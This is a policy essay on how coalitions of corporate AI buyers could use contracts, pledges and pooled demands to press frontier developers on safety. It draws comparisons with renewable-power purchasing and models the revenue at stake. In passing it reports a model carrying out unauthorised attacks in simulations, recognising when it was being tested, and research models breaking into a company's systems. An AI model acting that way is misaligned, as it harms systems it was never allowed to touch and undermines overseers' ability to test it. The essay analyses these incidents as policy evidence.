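The bank can report that all its AI spending meets its safety conditions, even though Model B, which helps write the developer's next model, gets no more outside scrutiny than before. If the developer already had Model A tested for all its customers, the bank's condition has had no effect.

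A developer could go further and sell coalition members a special edition with extra safeguards, while selling the ordinary edition to everyone else. Developers already commonly set different terms for different customers. OpenAI, for example, offers some of its cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to customers it has vetted. The special edition might protect members from some harm, but it would do little for the rest of the world, much as a contract to buy power from an existing dam does little for the climate. Both arrangements assign the better part of the supply to the customers who asked for it.

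Product-level conditions can still help. Building a safeguard once for all models may cost less than maintaining two versions, so a demand about Model A could improve Model B too. Released models also cause problems of their own. Jackson cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

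OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would keep using the same base model to develop later versions while working on the failings. A purchasing condition that covered only products on sale would have been satisfied on the day OpenAI cancelled the release, whatever the company then did with the model internally. OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction between release and development. It requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for models that reach "Critical", even if OpenAI never plans to sell them.

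Buyers might set a company-level condition requiring the hypothetical developer to have outsiders test any model more capable than those it sells before staff can give that model access to source code. Compliance would be hard to check because the developer holds most of the evidence and decides who sees it.

### A safety attestation

The weakest instrument would probably be an attestation, a statement by an auditor or standards body that a developer followed certain practices during a given period. It would resemble an unbundled certificate if the developer sold or displayed it separately from its products, with no safety terms in customers' contracts. A bank could then use a careless developer's model, pay towards a careful developer's attestation, and advertise its support for safe AI.

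An attestation could still give buyers information they can compare, and the fees might pay for audits that would otherwise lack funding. It would have more influence if many customers refused to buy without one, but then their refusal would be changing the developer's conduct, and the attestation would serve as evidence.

The likely failure is the same as in Europe's certificate market, where much of the money went to old dams. Developers that already met the standard would be the first to get the attestation. If a new measure cost $100 million a year and the attestation earned a developer $2 million, the developer would have little reason to adopt the measure for the fee and would instead seek a standard that described what it already did.

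Developers may also write the standard themselves. OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. These could be useful, but standards that competitors agree among themselves tend to stay close to what all of them can meet.

An attestation can also become outdated quickly. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's isolation of its research models in June 2026, the approval would have looked badly mistaken within weeks.

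### A multi-year contract for a new measure

A buyer could instead commit money for several years on condition that the developer takes a step it has not yet taken. The bank might agree to spend $50 million a year for three years if, within six months, the developer lets outside testers examine its strongest internal models. If the developer misses the deadline or later stops the testing, the bank could leave without penalty.

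This is closest to a power purchase agreement for a wind farm that doesn't exist yet. The contract names a new action and a date, so the bank has something definite to compare with the baseline. Three years of income also suits a measure with continuing costs, such as a permanent team of testers.

But a frontier developer doesn't usually need one bank's contract to finance a safety measure in the way a wind farm needs a buyer to get a loan. The contract may be more useful for reducing the risk that a developer loses customers when it delays a model. According to Jackson, some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, in effect punishing OpenAI for being careful.

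The bank could promise to keep paying for the existing model for six months if the developer postponed the next one on safety grounds. That would protect $25 million of revenue in the months when the developer was most tempted to release the new model anyway. An outside tester would have to confirm the reason, because otherwise the developer could call any late product a safety delay. Nobody appears to have tried such a clause, but it copies the part of a PPA that matters most to lenders, protection in a bad year.

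Buyers could also borrow from proposals for public procurement. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on outside assessment of developers' safety and security, suggests that governments could require an audit before buying AI services for sectors such as health and defence. It also recommends that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurance condition would apply to the company as well as the product, and a buyer can check a policy document fairly easily. The insurer would have a reason to examine the developer's practices because its own money would be at stake, although it might exclude the worst disasters from the policy.

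A contract of this kind fails if the developer was about to introduce the measure anyway, or if the wording covers only the model the bank uses. It also fails if the bank depends so heavily on the model that both sides know it won't leave.

Purchasing conditions would go out of date faster for AI than for electricity. A wind farm generates much the same product in its fifteenth year as in its first, while OpenAI rearranged its research systems within months of one incident. A three-year AI contract would therefore need a yearly review of its conditions, with the original measures kept as a minimum.

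### A pooled contract

Several buyers could sign the same condition and share its cost. Suppose an outside review of a developer's internal models costs $5 million a year. For one bank that spends $50 million a year with the developer, that is 10 percent of its spending. Twenty customers of that size would each pay $250,000, or 0.5 percent. The developer would also answer one set of questions instead of twenty. That was part of the appeal of the standard documents that American public agencies wrote through the GovAI Coalition.

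Pooling may work better for company-level conditions than for electricity. Each new member of a renewable-energy pool adds demand, so the project has to grow or the members have to share its output, but one review of a developer's training practices can serve twenty customers as well as one.

The same feature gives banks a reason to stay out of the pool. A twenty-first bank benefits from the review without paying for it, and if enough banks reason this way, the pool never forms. Members would need something extra, such as access to the full report while outsiders see only a summary.

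Buyers may also have to weaken their demands to reach agreement. A hospital group might want a limit on how the developer uses unreleased models, a retailer might care only about customer data, and a software company might fear losing early access to the next release. The easiest condition for all of them to accept is one the developer already meets. A smaller pool with a demanding condition would probably change the developer's conduct more than a large pool that asks for a published framework, at least if the developer cares about the smaller pool's business.

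Coalition members that also sell AI might favour conditions that they already meet and their rivals don't, just as large electricity buyers have favoured accounting rules that suit them.

### A public pledge with a target date

A pledge would commit each member, by a stated year, to buy only from developers that meet certain conditions. It requires less of buyers at first than a contract does, so more of them might join. Developers would have time to prepare for the demand. Politicians who wanted a safety law could also cite the pledge as evidence that business supported one, as South Korean politicians did with RE100.

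Its main weakness is that the baseline changes over time. If 200 companies had promised in early 2024 that by 2027 they would buy only from frontier developers with published safety frameworks, their score would now be close to 100 percent. California's law and the developers' own decisions would explain nearly all of that score, although the pledge might have helped the law to pass.

Target dates that suit power stations are also too distant for AI. Companies joining RE100 can choose a target year more than a decade away, but OpenAI paused training, reorganised its research systems and cancelled a release between August and October 2026. Members of an AI pledge with a 2030 deadline could buy several generations of models before it required anything of them. Deadlines of six or twelve months would make more sense, with a new list of measures each year that excludes those already common.

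Members could also postpone their deadlines when keeping the promise became inconvenient, as some RE100 members have. An AI buyer would have an excuse to do so whenever the developer with the best model didn't meet the coalition's demands.

A pledge could still be a step toward contract terms. If members announced the measure they wanted and then wrote it into their contract renewals within a year, developers would have notice and a financial reason to act.

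### Where the electricity comparison breaks down

Unlike renewable electricity, which is easily counted in megawatt-hours, safety has no agreed unit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error, without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

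Buyers would therefore have to ask for actions instead of amounts, which makes shallow compliance possible. If buyers demanded tests for deception, one developer could run automated questions for a weekend, another could have specialists work for two months, and both could satisfy the demand. Even a thorough test may mislead. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how the model would behave outside one.

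Clean power also adds up in a way that safety may not. If only nine of ten planned wind farms open, the grid still gets roughly nine-tenths of the expected clean electricity, but one careless AI developer in ten may cause a disaster that affects everyone.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one is 4.9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the total behaves:

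| | Four developers that meet buyers' conditions | Fifth developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conditions | 1% each | 1% | 4.9% |
| Four improve | 0.1% each | 1% | 1.4% |
| Four improve and the fifth takes more risks | 0.1% each | 5% | 5.4% |

In the second row, buyers have achieved a great deal without reaching every developer. In the third, the fifth developer exploits its rivals' caution, and the overall risk ends up higher than before. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and that some barely sell to businesses. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products. A buyer coalition has no purchases to withhold from a company like that.

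The comparison is less discouraging for smaller harms. If careful isolation at four developers prevents four break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, the would-be victims are better off whatever the fifth developer does. Buyers could therefore make stronger claims about preventing limited incidents than about reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

The most awkward difference is that a PPA pays for the output of a particular wind farm, while payments to an AI developer support the whole company, including research on models that may be more dangerous than the one the customer uses. If the bank pays $50 million and the new safety measure costs $5 million, the other $45 million covers the service and whatever else the developer chooses to fund.

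Whether this makes the contract harmful depends on what the bank would otherwise have done. If it would have spent the same amount with the same developer, the condition adds a safeguard without adding to the developer's income. If the condition moves the bank's money from a careless developer to a careful one, the effect is probably good. But if the coalition's approval persuades cautious companies to buy AI they would have avoided, some of the extra revenue will pay for faster development. Buyers could limit this by paying the outside testers directly, so that at least the money for testing can't fund anything else.

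## How much pressure AI buyers could apply

Customers that together provide 5 percent of a large AI developer's revenue could probably persuade it to accept a safety condition that costs it little, such as an outside review of its internal models. They would struggle to win one that delays or weakens its best models, because those models earn far more than the developer would lose if the customers left. Both judgements rest on rough numbers, since developers reveal little about their customers and no group of companies appears to have left an AI supplier over safety.

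### When a developer gains by complying

A developer that cares only about money gains by accepting a safety condition if:

**p × s × (1 − r) × m × R > C**

The left side is the profit the developer can expect to lose by refusing. R is its yearly revenue, s is the coalition's share of that revenue, and p is the chance that its members actually leave. The share of lost sales that other customers would replace is r, and the margin, m, is the share of each lost dollar that would have been profit. C is the yearly cost of complying.

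OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue extrapolates a shorter period's sales to a full year, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure. Every other value in this example is an assumption.

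| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R, yearly revenue | $50 billion | Reported |
| s, coalition's share | 5% | Assumed |
| p, chance that members leave | 30% | Assumed |
| r, lost sales that others replace | 50% | Assumed |
| m, margin | 40% | Assumed |
| **Expected loss from refusing** | **$150 million a year** | 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.40 × $50 billion |

On these numbers, OpenAI would gain by accepting any condition that cost it less than $150 million a year. The outside review in the earlier pooled-contract example cost $5 million, well below that limit. A single bank spending $50 million a year would threaten only $3 million of OpenAI's profit, too little to justify the review. Fifty such banks would make up the 5 percent.

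Doubling p, s or m doubles the result, but some of them could be further from their assumed values than others. The next table changes one term at a time, across ranges that are also assumed.

| Term | Range | Expected loss from refusing | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance that members leave | 2% to 80% | $10 million to $400 million | 40 |
| r, lost sales that others replace | 95% to 10% | $15 million to $270 million | 18 |
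| s, coalition's share | 1% to 15% | $30 million to $450 million | 15 |
| m, margin | 20% to 60% | $75 million to $225 million | 3 |

The chance that members leave, p, matters most. A group that only signs a statement may have almost no intention of leaving, while a group that has already tested a replacement may be nearly certain to leave. Buyers also control p more directly than the other terms. It would have to exceed 20 percent to justify a measure that costs $100 million a year.

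Even if the buyers were certain to leave, a developer would lose only $500 million a year, and a weak model can cost it more than that. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue was about 20 percent below the company's expectations, at least partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. This implies a revenue shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year. If the model explains a fifth of that, OpenAI is losing $1 billion of profit a year at the assumed margin. A developer that expected a safety condition to hurt its next model this badly would give up the coalition's business rather than accept the condition.

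### Who the customers are

Businesses provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. OpenAI depends less on them because it also earns money from ChatGPT's large public audience through subscriptions and advertising, though it says its revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. A coalition of companies would therefore probably have more influence over Anthropic than over OpenAI.

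Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its prospectus gives unusual detail about who buys AI. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they provided 74 percent of revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. These customers spent an average of $2.2 million each. At that average, about 800 of them would make up 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which is nearly twice as many companies as RE100 has recruited in twelve years.

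One very large customer could have the same weight. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5 percent each on average. None exceeded 10 percent, whereas in 2025 two customers had accounted for 12 percent each. Anthropic did not name them. As with clean-power contracts, a few large buyers could apply more pressure than hundreds of smaller ones combined.

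Most companies could afford to pay for better safety. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and these payments made up less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses in the third quarter, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If Anthropic raised its prices by 10 percent, their expenses would rise by less than 0.01 percent.

A coalition could therefore offer to pay more as well as threaten to leave. If members with 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue paid 1 percent more, OpenAI would receive an extra $25 million a year, five times the cost of the outside review. OpenAI also wouldn't have to guess whether the members were bluffing, as it would if they threatened to leave.

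### How easily they could leave

AI customers can leave much more easily than a company with a 15-year power contract. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's article based on Reuters reporting about the prospectus. According to Sacra, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services at the end of September, less than the $17 billion Anthropic had earned in the previous three months.

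Many customers move their spending between AI companies. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better for a task. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

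These customers moved, or threatened to, over performance, competition and price. Their behavior shows that leaving is practical, but not that companies would do it for safety. A bank that left on principle might return as soon as its old supplier released a much better model, and a developer that expected this would not take its threat to leave very seriously.

A coalition also needs another supplier to switch to. If no leading developer meets its condition, members would have to give up the best models, and few would do that. The threat to switch is more believable if at least one leading developer already complies, and the condition could still change how its rivals behave.

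Developers gain and lose so many customers that they may not notice when some leave over safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no customer example, but a buyer could copy the tactic for free by telling a losing bidder which safety practice decided the contract.

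### When other customers would replace them

Whether a developer can replace lost sales depends largely on its computing capacity. If customers want more computing than it can supply, it can sell the capacity a departing bank was using to someone else. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Sacra, it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If some customers had left, Anthropic could have bought less of it and lost little profit.

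OpenAI may currently be short of demand. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders attribute the company's flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending. A departing customer would probably be harder to replace now than a few months ago.

Spare capacity also raises the margin on lost sales. Fried notes that Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments, however much capacity it uses. When a customer leaves and its share of the chips sits idle, the developer's costs hardly fall, so most of the lost revenue is lost profit. A developer's reported margin is therefore a poor guide to m. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore, but losing customers would not make it profitable.

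The two terms therefore tend to move together, which makes buyers' influence more variable than the earlier table suggests. Here are two cases for the same coalition, with every value except R assumed:

| | Developer short of chips | Developer with idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales that others replace | 90% | 10% |
| Margin on lost sales | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss from refusing | $15 million | $540 million |

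A coalition would do best to make its demands when a developer has just opened new data centres or released a disappointing model. At other times, growth in sales to other buyers can more than make up for any loss of the coalition's business. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Developers sign long computing contracts while their customers sign short ones, so buyers could also offer longer spending commitments. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, some running to 2045, according to Sacra. Like a wind farm's owner, it owes fixed payments for years and can't be sure of its income. If twenty banks each promised to spend $50 million a year for three years, their $3 billion would increase Anthropic's contracted future revenue by more than a fifth. Such a promise might win buyers more than a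 threat to leave, at least when growth is slow and investors are nervous.

### The cloud companies' conflicting interests

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in the strongest position to impose a condition, and have the most complicated reasons for doing so. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces, where businesses rent computing and software. Fried points out that all three also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The three companies are also among the world's largest corporate buyers of renewable power, so they know how purchasing coalitions work.

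If these marketplaces sold only models whose developers met a safety condition, they would affect far more revenue than a typical group of customers could. Some customers would buy directly from the developer instead, but many prefer to use a supplier their company has already approved.

A cloud company would have to apply a coalition's condition to its own models too, and it would benefit from a condition that its rivals found harder to meet. If a bank on Google's cloud replaced Anthropic's Claude with Google's Gemini, Google would keep the customer and no longer have to share the revenue, though its Anthropic shares would lose a little value. Amazon and Google reportedly keep about 16 cents of every dollar they collect for Anthropic and can see its prices and contract terms, which would help them judge how a condition would affect a competitor. A coalition could admit cloud companies but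 let only companies that don't sell AI draft its conditions.

Buying through a cloud company can also make a coalition's spending look smaller than it is. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer spends $1 on a model this way, OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Fifty banks that spent $2.5 billion on OpenAI's models through a cloud company might therefore account for only about 1 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue, not 5 percent.

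### What customers have won so far

Business customers have already changed AI suppliers' terms, mostly to protect themselves. Early on, many worried that a model would learn their secrets and repeat them to a competitor. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models by default on data that businesses sent through its programming interface. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said customers clearly wanted this. Later that year Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain paying customers against copyright claims over what their models produced.

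No formal coalition negotiated these changes. Many customers wanted the same thing, suppliers could offer it fairly cheaply, and a supplier that refused risked losing sales to one that agreed. All three conditions are weaker when buyers make demands about how a developer handles its unreleased models, partly because each bank can leave the bargaining to others.

A buyer's self-interest can still help other people. A developer that has to pay its customers' copyright damages has a reason to stop its models from copying protected work. Buyers could apply the same approach to safety by demanding compensation if any of a developer's models, released or not, breaks into their systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, a bank could reasonably see this as protection for itself, and the developer would have another reason to contain its research models. Such a promise may be worth less in a catastrophe,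 since Anthropic's prospectus warns that the liabilities from one could exceed its insurance.

Private companies have also worked together on AI purchasing, but without jointly threatening to drop suppliers. The Data & Trust Alliance, whose early members included Walmart, Mastercard and American Express, launched in December 2021 with 55 questions for assessing bias in hiring software. It later published standards for recording where data came from. The questions can help job applicants as well as employers, who may face lawsuits if the software discriminates. But members don't appear to have promised to reject suppliers with poor answers, and the early members also included IBM and Meta, which develop AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, offers standard contract clauses, but its members don't have to use them.

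### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The most public attempt by a customer to change an AI developer's rules was the US Department of Defense's effort to remove Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

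Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

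Courts have split over the department's response. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a different law. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses that the department considered authorised.

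The department showed that p in the inequality was close to 1, but Anthropic still refused. The contract's full value equaled about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and 0.6 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Other customers replaced the lost business many times over. Anthropic may also have cared about the restrictions for their own sake, which a profit calculation leaves out.

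The designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic risked losing much more than one contract. A private coalition, such as a group of banks, could not copy the department's methods because it has no legal power to tell other companies what to buy.

The dispute also shows that a developer may lose some customers by satisfying others. The inequality can account for this if C includes the profit lost from customers who leave because the developer complied. Suppose customers worth 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue object to a new restriction, and there is a 60 percent chance that they leave. With the same assumed replacement rate and margin as before, OpenAI would expect to lose $120 million by complying. Given the coalition's $150 million threat, OpenAI would then have a financial reason to comply only if the other costs of complying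 were below $30 million.

Conditions on how customers use a model are the most likely to cause this problem. Fried reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. If buyers demanded stricter enforcement, Anthropic might have to give up as much revenue as a sizeable coalition provides. It would have other reasons to agree, since outside experts believe much of this use was large-scale querying of Claude to train other models. Outside testing of unreleased models would probably upset fewer customers, because it doesn't restrict what they can do.

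### Buyers as a lobby for AI law

Buyers could also ask governments to require safety measures. A law would cover even developers that sell little to businesses, and developers could not avoid it by finding less demanding customers. Competition law usually restricts joint lobbying less than joint refusals to buy from a supplier.

Amodei's November essay gives buyers a specific programme to support or oppose. It proposes that American law cover five areas:

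- risk assessments by developers
- outside testing and audits
- evaluators who work inside developers with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint
- a slower overall pace of development at the frontier

Legal requirements for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would suit most buyers. They would give a bank information it would otherwise have to negotiate for, and all the leading developers would bear the cost. Some developers already do part of what would be required. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, so a law requiring them would mainly change its competitors' conduct and make it harder for Anthropic to stop.

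Buyers have more reason to resist the limits on speed. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait need not delay sales of the stronger model, but it would probably delay its successors. A software company that competes by offering the newest model might lobby against the rule, while a hospital that has to retest its systems after every upgrade might welcome it. A coalition that included both might support only the audits.

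The political prospects have improved but are still uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. As in South Korea, buyers would probably be most useful to politicians who already want a reform.

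Support from companies that don't develop AI could be especially useful to Amodei's plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Two rivals, Altman and Elon Musk, had responded favourably to the earlier proposals in his September essay, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. But Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A rule that slows every developer could protect Anthropic's lead.

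Banks and hospitals would be more credible supporters because slower progress would do them some harm and, unlike an AI developer, they would not gain a lead over competitors. Their support would carry less weight if their trade associations opposed the same bill, or if Anthropic organised the campaign. They could avoid looking like Anthropic's allies by backing only parts of the plan and asking for changes, such as having an independent body choose the evaluators.
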